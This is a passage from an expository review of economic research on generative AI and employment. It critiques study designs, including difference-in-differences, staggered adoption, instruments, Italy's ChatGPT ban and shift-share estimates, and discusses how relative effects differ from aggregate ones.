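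The two groups of workplaces also differ less in chatbot use than it may seem, since many people used chatbots at workplaces that didn't encourage it. The comparison group may include employers that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge would push their estimates towards zero. They also argue that effects on non-adopters have been negligible, which is a claim about total rather than relative effects.

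### American firms that advertise for AI staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the United States in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used LinkedIn profiles to count junior and senior employees at 281,111 firms, and job advertisements to find out which firms had adopted AI. Of 199 million advertisements, 603,152 contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". From these, they used a language model to pick out the 131,845 for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one of them.

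Only 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the sample, qualified as adopters. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms, and were far more likely to be in the information sector. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters their junior employment was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to.

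The researchers also ran a triple difference, comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter. This removes the effect of anything that shrinks a whole firm evenly or hurts juniors throughout a broad sector. The estimate was again about 9%. At adopting firms, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations also declined by about 7% relative to junior jobs in less exposed ones, as one would expect if AI were replacing juniors' work.

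As in the payroll records, the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80%, but they get that figure by dividing 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the fall is closer to a quarter of their usual junior hiring. Fewer juniors also left, which offset part of the loss.

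The timing is puzzling because the group's junior employment was already falling behind by the end of March 2023, when, judging by the monthly counts, fewer than a fifth of the eventual adopters could have posted their first such advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which fits this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't test it directly.

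They also ran an event study that lines firms up by the date of their first advertisement. In this analysis, junior employment was flat for two years before adoption, began to fall about six months after it and was 8% lower after two years. This is hard to reconcile with eventual adopters in general cutting junior jobs from early 2023, because those that adopted in 2024 should then show a decline before adoption.

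A firm that advertises for an AI specialist is probably expanding, and firms that hire quickly in one year tend to slow down in the next, so some of the decline after adoption could be a return to normal. This alone would not explain why only junior employment fell, but firms often cut back on trainees first.

### When firms adopt at different dates

An event study of adoption can go wrong in a way that economists fully understood only around 2020. Suppose that each firm would have kept 100 juniors without AI, and that AI removes five of those jobs in the first year after a firm adopts it and ten more in the second.

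| Junior employees | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in 2023 | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Firm B, adopts in 2024 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

For years the standard method was a regression with a constant for each firm, a constant for each year and a single effect of adoption. With these two firms, its estimate is the average of two comparisons:

2023: change at A − change at B = −5 − 0 = −5
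2024: change at B − change at A = −5 − (−10) = +5
estimate = (−5 + 5) / 2 = 0

Both firms lost jobs to AI, but the regression estimates no effect. This is because it uses firm A as the unaffected comparison for firm B in 2024, when A is still losing jobs to AI. If the effect grew even faster, the estimate would have the wrong sign. The problem disappears if the full effect is immediate and the same for every firm, which is unlikely for a technology that people take years to learn.

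Kharazian and colleagues and Hosseini and Lichtinger both use a remedy by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. It estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, and compares them only with firms that haven't adopted yet:

effect(g, t) = change from g − 1 to t at firms that adopted in year g − the same change at firms that had not adopted by year t

If a third firm, C, never adopts AI and keeps its 100 juniors, comparing the other firms with it gives an estimated effect on firm A of −5 in 2023 and −15 in 2024, and on firm B of −5 in 2024. All three estimates are correct, and their average is −8.3. Without firm C, the 2024 effects could not be estimated, because firms A and B had both adopted AI by then.

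The Danish study avoids the same problem by dating the event to November 2022 for everyone, since its survey didn't record when each person started using chatbots. Neither approach corrects for selection. If firm B would have shrunk anyway, the modern method still attributes the decline to AI, as the old one did.

### What firms spend on AI

Kharazian and colleagues count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. This rule excludes one-off experiments and gives a precise date of adoption. They split adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third averaged $33.67 a month per employee, and the rest averaged $2.78.

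The preferred comparison is with firms that later adopted AI at a similar intensity but had not yet done so. Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders had 10.2% more employees than expected from this comparison, and 12.0% more entry-level employees. The light spenders showed no significant change in either.

The researchers conclude that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", and they advise young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI. Neither follows from the evidence. The firms that spent heavily on AI were small, averaging 27 employees, and their headcount had typically grown by 8.9% in the year before they adopted it. Comparing them with similar firms that adopted later is sensible, but it doesn't explain why one start-up buys AI in March and another in November. If a start-up buys it in the month it raises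 money, the hiring that follows would have happened anyway.

The study's checks suggest that this matters. Total headcount already differed significantly between heavy spenders and their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, and in 8 of the 11 when the comparison group was firms that never adopted. The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes most software and internet firms.

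Even a real gain in jobs at firms that adopt AI may not raise total employment. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" (*AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, 2026). In that case, some of the jobs they add would be lost at other firms.

Payroll headcounts also omit freelancers. Ryan Stevens of Ramp studied firms that bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. More than half had stopped entirely by the second quarter of 2025. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), the firms that had relied most on freelancers cut that spending most and increased their AI spending most, adding about 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut.

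The firms might have hired employees or dropped the projects, so this doesn't show that 3 cents of AI did a dollar's worth of work. Selection is also a problem, because Stevens ranked firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in one quarter of 2022. A firm with a big one-off project in that quarter would rank high and then spend less on freelancers afterwards, even without AI. He acknowledges that the top group's spending was already unusually high in late 2021, but points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted. The study is still a useful warning that a firm can replace outside labour while its own headcount stays the same or grows.

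### What executives report

Another approach is to ask managers how AI has affected their firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a larger cut of 1.2%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How much firms spending on AI and what will happen to headcounts* (2026). Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

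These answers don't require a comparison group, so selection into adoption can't bias them in the usual way, but they depend on each executive's guess about what would have happened without AI. An executive can fairly reliably report a decision to replace a department with software. She is less likely to know whether the firm would have hired four more trainees without AI, and she may have reasons to blame AI for layoffs or to deny that it played a part. Executives' forecasts are more informative about current hiring than about the future, since a firm that expects to need fewer people may already be recruiting less.

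### Changes inside organizations

Evidence that AI has changed the content of work is stronger than evidence that it has changed the amount of work. In the Danish survey, 8% of chatbot users whose employers did not promote the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 17% of those whose employers did. More than a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about a quarter was fitting AI into existing procedures. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, largely because their students used it.

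Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. This could explain how a tool can save people time without changing their hours or pay. For example, tax records would not show that a teacher saved an hour on lesson plans and spent it looking for AI-written homework.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares people across Europe who use computers at work and have the same kind of job. Those who used AI were 12.9 percentage points more likely than non-users to report that technology had taken over some of their tasks, and 10.1 points more likely to report new tasks. These are workers' own impressions, and people who like trying new tools may be more likely both to use AI and to notice such changes.

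Employers are also changing the jobs they advertise. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to rate how exposed the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements were to AI. Average exposure fell in 2023 and later partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed kinds of job. Another 39% came from changes to the tasks within the same kind of job, and the rest came from the two combined. But the study covers all employers, whether or not they use AI, so it can't show that AI caused the changes.

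Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after ChatGPT's release, the tasks AI can do most easily became less common in adopting firms' junior job advertisements, relative to other firms, but not in their senior ones. The result for juniors is only marginally significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over senior staff's work. This is a little discouraging, because experiments have found that AI helps inexperienced people most, which gave some reason to hope that employers would give them harder work.

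There is little evidence yet on whether AI flattens hierarchies. The closest is from Kharazian and colleagues, who measured the share of employees at manager level or above. That share fell by 1.5 percentage points at firms that spent heavily on AI and rose by 0.7 points at light spenders. The number of managers at heavy spenders grew by about 7%, but the number of junior staff grew faster, as one would expect in any young, expanding firm. A smaller share of managers also doesn't necessarily mean fewer layers of management. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* reports that adoption shifted employment towards more skilled occupations in Italian firms. This fits the American finding on seniority better than the Danish one.

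Danish chatbot users also changed occupation more often. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter better-paid work by giving them expertise they lack. But the surveys didn't record exactly when each person started using a chatbot, so, as the researchers acknowledge, people may instead have changed jobs first and turned to a chatbot because the work was new to them. There was no similar trend before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were just people who tend to change jobs, but doesn't show whether the job change or the chatbot use came first.

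### Why the results disagree

The three main studies give a decline, no change and an increase in the employment of beginners.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Comparison group | Data through | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | Other workplaces in the same occupations | December 2024 | Share of staff changed by less than 0.33 points |
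| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for someone to integrate AI | All other firms in the sample | March 2025 | Employment down 9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Top third by AI spending per employee | Later heavy spenders | February 2026 | Employment up 12% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, light spenders | Other firms that paid for AI | Later light spenders | February 2026 | No significant change |

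Imprecision in the estimates doesn't fully explain the difference between Denmark and the United States. If Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had lost 9% of their young workers, who make up about 8% of staff, the young workers' share would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. That is twice the largest change that the Danish estimates allow.

National differences are unlikely to explain why the studies disagree, mainly because two of the studies that disagree with each other are both American. Danish firms can also hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danes take up AI at a similar rate, although *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large gaps in adoption between the United States and Europe as a whole. Young people's employment has also fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI.

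The difference in period explains even less of the disagreement, because the 9% decline had appeared by the middle of 2024, which the Danish data cover. AI tools have improved enormously since December 2024, so more recent data could still change the Danish result.

How researchers define adoption matters more. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey in which two-thirds of firms had employees who used AI, but only about a quarter invested in it. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's procedures around AI, and plausibly only the bigger step eliminates junior jobs. The Danish workplaces with encouragement, training and a company chatbot came somewhat closer to the bigger step, but they may still have changed less than the American firms that hired specialists.

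This can't be the whole explanation, because the heavy spenders in the Ramp data had also committed themselves to AI, and they hired more beginners. Among the light spenders, the 95% confidence interval for the change in entry-level employment runs from roughly −5% to +2%, which excludes a fall of 9%. These firms averaged 193 employees, and the researchers classified seniority with the same Revelio data that Hosseini and Lichtinger used.

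That leaves selection, which I would expect to produce roughly this pattern.

Ramp's heavy spenders were start-ups that were already growing fast. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were large firms, many of them in industries that had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The Danish comparison is between more similar firms. Within an occupation, firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether they encouraged chatbots. Firms that encouraged chatbots may still differ from those that didn't in ways the registers don't record, but employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT.

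The Danish study therefore deserves the most weight on whether the employers that adopted chatbots were the ones that stopped hiring young people, and through 2024 they were not. This counts against the simplest explanation of the payroll results, that firms adopt AI and then need fewer beginners. It doesn't rule out an effect of AI on employers that held back on hiring before adopting anything, or on competitors of the firms that did adopt. It also can't settle what happens at the few firms that reorganize around AI. To study those, researchers would need an *instrument* for adoption, meaning something that leads some firms to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

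## Using rollouts, bans and instruments

The dates when companies review their software contracts can serve as an instrument for AI adoption. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers all have to approve new software, and it is easiest to get them together when an existing contract is due for review. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 firms that already kept their code on GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, and Dillon works at Microsoft Research. In January 2023, GitHub began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to companies. A firm with a review in February could buy it then, while a firm with a review in November needed a separate round of approvals to buy it sooner. The study uses the review schedule as it stood in December 2022, before Copilot was on sale to companies.

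### The conditions an instrument must meet

An instrument is useful only if it changes adoption. Twelve months after their reviews, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

It also has to be *as good as random*, which here means that firms with early and late reviews would have changed their hiring in the same way without Copilot. The two groups were similar in most respects, but the early firms were larger because GitHub's sales staff had once pursued the biggest customers at the start of the year. Allowing large and small firms to follow different trends barely changed the results.

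The hardest condition to defend is the *exclusion restriction*, that the review affects hiring only through Copilot. It would fail if firms also set their hiring budgets at these reviews. Raymond and Dillon looked at reviews held before Copilot's launch and found no effect on technical hiring. They also found that the later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze. The method also requires that a review not lead any firm to adopt Copilot later than it otherwise would have.

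A year after review, firms hired 7.9 log points (7.6%) fewer technical workers than firms still waiting. But only about 19 in every 100 had adopted Copilot because of the review. If the review affected nobody else, those 19 must account for the whole decline:

effect of adoption = effect of review on hiring / effect of review on adoption
= −7.9 / 0.193 = −41 log points, or about 34% fewer hires

The researchers' preferred quarterly estimate is a fall of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from −61% to +9%. Dividing by a small number magnifies bias as well as noise, so if reviews lowered hiring by 1% for some other reason, the estimated effect of Copilot would be off by about 5%. The calculation also treats a firm that adopted Copilot last week like one that adopted it a year ago.

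The decline came almost entirely from junior workers in jobs that are mostly coding. At firms that adopted the product because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and departures did not rise. This is the best evidence so far that adoption itself can reduce junior hiring, although it covers only one occupation and one product.

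In the same data, a simple comparison of firms that adopted Copilot with firms that never did can mislead, showing either a loss or a gain depending on the outcome chosen. Relative to never-adopters, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% after November 2022, while their technical headcount ended up 6.7% higher. Both gaps had begun to form before Copilot's launch, because the eventual adopters had hired heavily in 2021.

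### A staged rollout in customer support

The best-known rollout study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, which only two people were available to teach, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once. As a result, colleagues doing the same job gained access months apart.

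Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Much of this gap came from selection, since before the rollout the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour. The researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance, adjusted for growing experience, and estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The least skilled agents gained about 30%, and the most skilled hardly changed.

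The main weakness is that managers chose who went first. If they picked people who were about to improve anyway, the 15% estimate is too high. The researchers used the date when the first person on an agent's team got access as an instrument for the agent's own access date. The estimate rose to 0.55 problems an hour, so favouritism within teams probably didn't create the gain. But managers may also have favoured some teams over others. Agents still waiting could also have learned from colleagues who had the assistant, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

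Software outages offered a cleaner test of a narrower question, whether agents learned from the assistant, because neither managers nor agents chose when it failed. Agents who had been using it still worked faster during outages than they had before the rollout, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they had apparently learned from it.

Random assignment keeps managers' choices from biasing the comparison, but not every worker who receives a tool uses it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, customer service agents could send the AI's suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. In such cases, researchers can use random access as an instrument for actual use. If a company gives everyone a tool at once, researchers can only compare outcomes before and after. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that seasonal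 changes in developers' work can distort this comparison.

None of this shows what happens to jobs. A company whose agents work 15% faster could employ fewer of them or offer more support, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or overall demand for labour at the company they studied.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. Few Italian workers could have anticipated the block and none chose it, so researchers could compare them with workers in neighbouring countries who still had access.

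Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, stopping before the Easter holiday. On an average day, 23% of users did some productive work on a public project. The ban changed this share by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Among less experienced users (those with accounts from 2017 or later), activity rose by 1.9 points, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down.

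That result is fragile. The rise in activity is only marginally significant, and the age of an account is a rough guide to experience. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasized a short-lived drop in the number of users releasing software. Searches for ways around the ban jumped within days, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot and other chatbots. The researchers had no record of who stopped using ChatGPT, so they couldn't divide the effect by the change in use, as Raymond and Dillon did. If the ban stopped only one developer in ten from using it, the effect on that developer would be ten times the average.

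*Beyond Code* (2025) makes better use of the ban by also following developers after it ended, with France and Portugal for comparison. An effect that appears when access stops and reverses when access returns is hard to attribute to anything other than the change in access.

Financial markets reacted much more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology fell by about 9% relative to less exposed ones during the ban. That fall is too large to be the value of one month's use, because at a share price of 15 to 20 times yearly profits, an entire month's profit is worth about half a percent of the firm. Investors may have feared a long ban, or something else may have hurt the same firms. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) measures something closer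 to actual use and finds that forecasts became less accurate during the ban.

### Freelance markets

AI should reduce demand for freelancers sooner than for employees. A client who no longer needs a copywriter can stop advertising jobs, whereas an employer has to lay someone off or wait for them to leave. Websites such as Upwork also record each job, bid and payment. Several teams have therefore compared types of freelance work before and after the release of new AI tools.

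Early studies found large effects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding by Demirci and colleagues that advertisements for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to more manual ones. Advertisements for image work fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short jobs, and Hui and colleagues found that even highly rated freelancers lost work and income. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Hui and colleagues studied both ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney. Studying two kinds of tool makes confounding less likely, because a confounder would have to hurt writers after one release and illustrators after another. But the releases were only months apart, at a time when demand for online services was still adjusting after the pandemic.

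These studies need the same parallel trends assumption as the payroll studies, even though no freelancer chose the release dates. They are also particularly prone to spillovers, because a translator who loses work can start bidding for data entry jobs the same day. Their categories may also be too coarse, since tasks within one occupation can differ greatly in exposure. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which covers freelancers in Kenya, makes this criticism of an Upwork study that compared broad markets such as text and programming.

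More recent data suggest the work is also changing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) finds that AI-related jobs on Upwork are shifting towards building AI into applications and producing video. It compares these jobs with separate records of ChatGPT use, but acknowledges that this can't show how far clients are replacing freelancers with AI.

### Shift-share instruments

Economists who want to study whole regions rarely find a ban or a rollout they can use, so they often construct an instrument by combining each region's earlier mix of industries (the *shares*) with the national growth of AI in each industry (the *shifts*). Suppose a country has two regions and two industries.

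| | Region A | Region B | National rise in share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, share of jobs | 60% | 20% | 30 points |
| Food processing, share of jobs | 40% | 80% | 5 points |

The predicted rise in AI use, in percentage points, is

region A = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20
region B = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10

Now suppose that AI use actually rose by 22 points in region A and 14 in region B, while employment grew by 1% and 3%. The instrument's estimate is the difference in employment growth that goes with the predicted difference, divided by the difference in actual use:

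effect = (1 − 3) / (22 − 14) = −0.25

Each additional point of AI use therefore lowers employment growth by a quarter of a percentage point. A direct comparison would give the same answer here because there are only two regions. With hundreds, the instrument excludes differences in AI use that industry mix doesn't predict, such as those caused by a local boom in which firms both hire people and buy software.

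It doesn't remove national shocks to an industry. If high interest rates lowered employment growth in finance by 5 points everywhere, region A would lose 0.4 × 5 = 2 points relative to region B because it has more finance. That would explain the entire gap, and the true effect of AI would be zero.

The estimate is causal only if either the shares or the shifts are as good as random. The first condition means that, without AI, employment would have grown at the same rate in regions with a lot of finance as in other regions. The second means that the industries that took up AI fastest were not doing unusually well or badly for other reasons. Relying on the second condition requires many more than two industries, so that unrelated shocks average out.

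Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to 722 American commuting zones from 2010 to 2021. The instrument combined each zone's mix of industries in 1990, before most modern information technology, with AI adoption by industry in the European Union. One standard deviation more AI exposure lowered the share of people in work by 0.98 percentage points and wages by 2.3%. Exposure didn't predict similar changes between 1980 and 2010, so a long-running decline in the same regions is a less likely explanation.

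Using European data removes shocks specific to the United States, but not those that hit an industry on both continents. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill jobs, where robots and imports had caused losses before. Huang controls for both, but given this pattern, the instrument may still reflect automation in general rather than AI. The measure of AI includes self-driving warehouse vehicles, and the study period ends before ChatGPT was released.

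*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar instrument for firms. It predicts the size of a firm's AI staff from the growth of AI staff at the companies that firm usually recruits from. If UnitedHealth often hires from Target and Target builds up an AI team, some of that expertise should reach UnitedHealth. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's exposure to AI reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14%, a larger estimate than without the instrument. But companies that recruit from each other often share customers and business conditions, so the instrument may not remove all confounding. The study also mostly covers the period before generative AI.

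### The Beijing wage estimate

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*. They used nearly 5 million job advertisements to measure AI exposure and pay in 1,383 neighbourhoods. In 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with wages about 17.5% lower. They interpret this as an effect of generative AI.

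The treatment date is doubtful because ChatGPT wasn't accessible in China, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note. Some people in Beijing will have got around the restrictions, and Chinese companies released their own chatbots during 2023. One would then expect a small effect in 2023 and a larger one in 2024, as use spread. The estimates, in log points relative to 2022, show the opposite:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
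|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6.5 | +2.3 | 0 | −19.3 | −10.3 |

The 2024 figure is not statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that the labour market may have begun to adjust, but a temporary shock unrelated to AI would look the same.

The earlier trend is also a problem, because wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply, well before ChatGPT. The estimates for 2020 and 2021 are not significantly different from zero, but they are very imprecise. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 9 log points for 2020, so the test would usually miss a relative decline of 8 points a year. Such a decline would by itself lower wages by an average of 12 points in 2023 and 2024, most of the 15.1 points the study attributes to AI over those two years. The advertisements go back to 2018, but the event study begins in 2020, so it omits years that could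 have shown a longer trend.

The study reports a joint test statistic of 0.095 for the two early years. A joint statistic can't be smaller than the one for a single year, and the statistic for 2020 alone is about 0.54, so the two results can't come from the same regression.

Beijing's technology companies faced a government crackdown from 2021, and they cluster in the most exposed neighbourhoods. The study controls for each neighbourhood's share of technology jobs, but it lets the effect of that share change only from 2023, two years after the crackdown began. The researchers also shuffled exposure among neighbourhoods 500 times and got a more extreme result only twice. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't test for other causes. Shuffling also breaks up the clusters of exposed neighbourhoods, which share economic shocks, so it probably exaggerates how unusual the real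 result is.

The data record average advertised pay, which falls when firms stop advertising for senior engineers, even if nobody earns less. Other studies of the wages people actually receive have found no comparable fall. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects on earnings larger than 2%, and starting salaries for young people in the American payroll data had no clear relationship with exposure. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for American occupations and found no significant change in job advertisements or layoffs.

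The study's shift-share instrument doesn't make the claim credible. He and colleagues describe it as based on national growth in AI-related jobs, but their equations use the *level* of exposure in each industry across other Beijing neighbourhoods. The instrument is therefore another measure of which neighbourhoods had exposed industries in 2018, including the technology firms that the government was about to restrict. It also fails the test for earlier trends (p = 0.004), as the researchers acknowledge. They say its estimate of −43.6 log points "aligns closely" with the main estimate of −15.1, but it is nearly three times as large.

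The study shows that advertised pay fell in Beijing's most exposed neighbourhoods relative to the rest of the city, but it gives little reason to attribute a 17.5% fall, or even most of the decline, to generative AI. The advertisements are dated, so a month-by-month analysis around the release of Chinese chatbots would be a better test.

### Short windows and particular firms

The best of these designs remove much of the confounding in comparisons of occupations or adopters, but they usually work only for a short time. The comparison of Copilot buyers ends when the last firm has its review, and the Italian comparison lasted less than a month. Firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier may also respond differently from enthusiasts who bought it immediately or firms that still refuse.

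The estimates are also local to the firms studied. A graduate whom a large company doesn't hire may find work at a smaller one, so the effect on total employment can differ. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge this limit and point out that contract reviews recur, so researchers could repeat the analysis for each new generation of AI tools. A series of these estimates could show whether the first-year effect on hiring is growing.

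Researchers can apply the same designs outside the labour market. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects and found that it changed the petitions but not their outcomes. Eleven weeks is too short to learn whether people lose the habit of organizing, or whether officials stop taking petitions seriously once anyone can produce one in seconds. If changes like these take years and reach every country, no staggered release will leave a comparison group without AI for long enough to measure them.

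## From relative effects to effects on the whole economy

Even a flawless rollout study measures only the difference in outcomes between people who had AI and people who didn't. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know how many jobs the whole country gained or lost because of AI. The two figures can differ in size and in sign, because AI can also affect the people who didn't have it.

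### What cancels out

An invented country has 100,000 jobs in exposed occupations and 100,000 in less exposed ones, and nothing changes except AI. In one scenario, AI removes 5% of the jobs in each group. The country loses 10,000 jobs, but the difference-in-differences estimate, in thousands of jobs, is −5 − (−5) = 0. In another, 5,000 people lose jobs in exposed occupations and all find work in less exposed ones. Total employment is unchanged, but the estimate is −5 − 5 = −10, because it counts each move twice, as a job lost in one group and a job gained in the other.

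With all effects as percentages of jobs, the total is

total effect = effect on less exposed jobs + exposed share of jobs × estimate

This gives −5 + 0.5 × 0 = −5% in the first scenario and 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0% in the second. The comparison provides the estimate but not the missing intercept, which is the effect on less exposed jobs.

In the American payroll records, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations, which had about 57% of their jobs, and rose by about 10% in the others. Suppose AI caused the whole difference between these growth rates. If it had no effect on less exposed occupations, young people's employment would have grown by 10% without AI instead of falling by 2%, so AI reduced their employment by 12 jobs for every 100 they had in 2022. If everyone it displaced went into a less exposed job, AI moved about 5 in every 100 young workers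 into those jobs and left their total employment unchanged. The growth rates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report are consistent with both possibilities.

Workers moving between occupations is only one way AI can affect the comparison group or people outside the study. The table gives invented examples in which each group starts with 100,000 jobs. Its figures are in thousands of jobs.

| What happens | Group with more AI | Comparison group | Estimate | True total |
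|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers change occupation | −5 | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| Adopters take customers from rivals | +5 | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| Lower prices leave people more to spend elsewhere | −5 | +8 | −13 | +3 |
| People who don't use AI get new tasks | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| All employers cut hiring because they expect AI | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Firms outside the sample hire the displaced | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

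Competition between firms is a particular problem for studies of adopters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* describes a study in which firms that adopted early forms of AI between 2010 and 2023 grew faster than others in their industries. They added jobs on net even in kinds of work where AI could replace more tasks. As with Ramp's heavy spenders, some of those jobs may have come from rivals.

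Effects through prices and incomes can spread much further. If AI makes accounting cheaper, clients can spend the savings on restaurant meals or building work, which creates jobs in occupations that researchers count as unaffected. An analysis in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, finds that one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with about 10% more output and 3.9% more employment by 2024. It compares industries within American states, after removing everything that affected an industry nationwide or a state as a whole. This is a sensible way to reduce confounding, but it also excludes the effects of any nationwide fall in an industry's prices and of any extra spending spread across a state. The gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. The article attributes this to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, though an unrelated trend that was already under way would look the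 same.

AI can also create work for people who don't use it. In Denmark, about 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot on the job reported extra work because of chatbots. If employers hired people to do that work, the comparison group would grow.

Large and small firms may prepare for AI differently. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies planned bigger cuts to routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more inclined to add technical jobs. A study that covers mostly large employers could therefore record the cuts and miss some of the new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their payroll results hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

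### The Danish case for small spillovers

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that their own comparison solves much of this problem. They found no effect of chatbots on users' pay or on employment at workplaces that encourage their use, and they conclude that chatbots had no meaningful effect on anyone else either, at least through 2024. They reason that adopters can affect other people only if the adopters' own position in the market changes, as when a workplace expands by hiring staff away from others.

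They support this with a model of the labour market, which rests on four premises:

1. Chatbots affect production only when a worker uses one.
2. Employers pay workers the value of what they produce, so users who become more productive earn more.
3. Total employment stays the same, so any worker whom an encouraging workplace gains comes from another workplace.
4. Customers respond to prices to a reasonable degree, both when they choose between firms and when they decide how much to buy.

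From these premises, the change in pay for non-users at workplaces that don't encourage chatbots is

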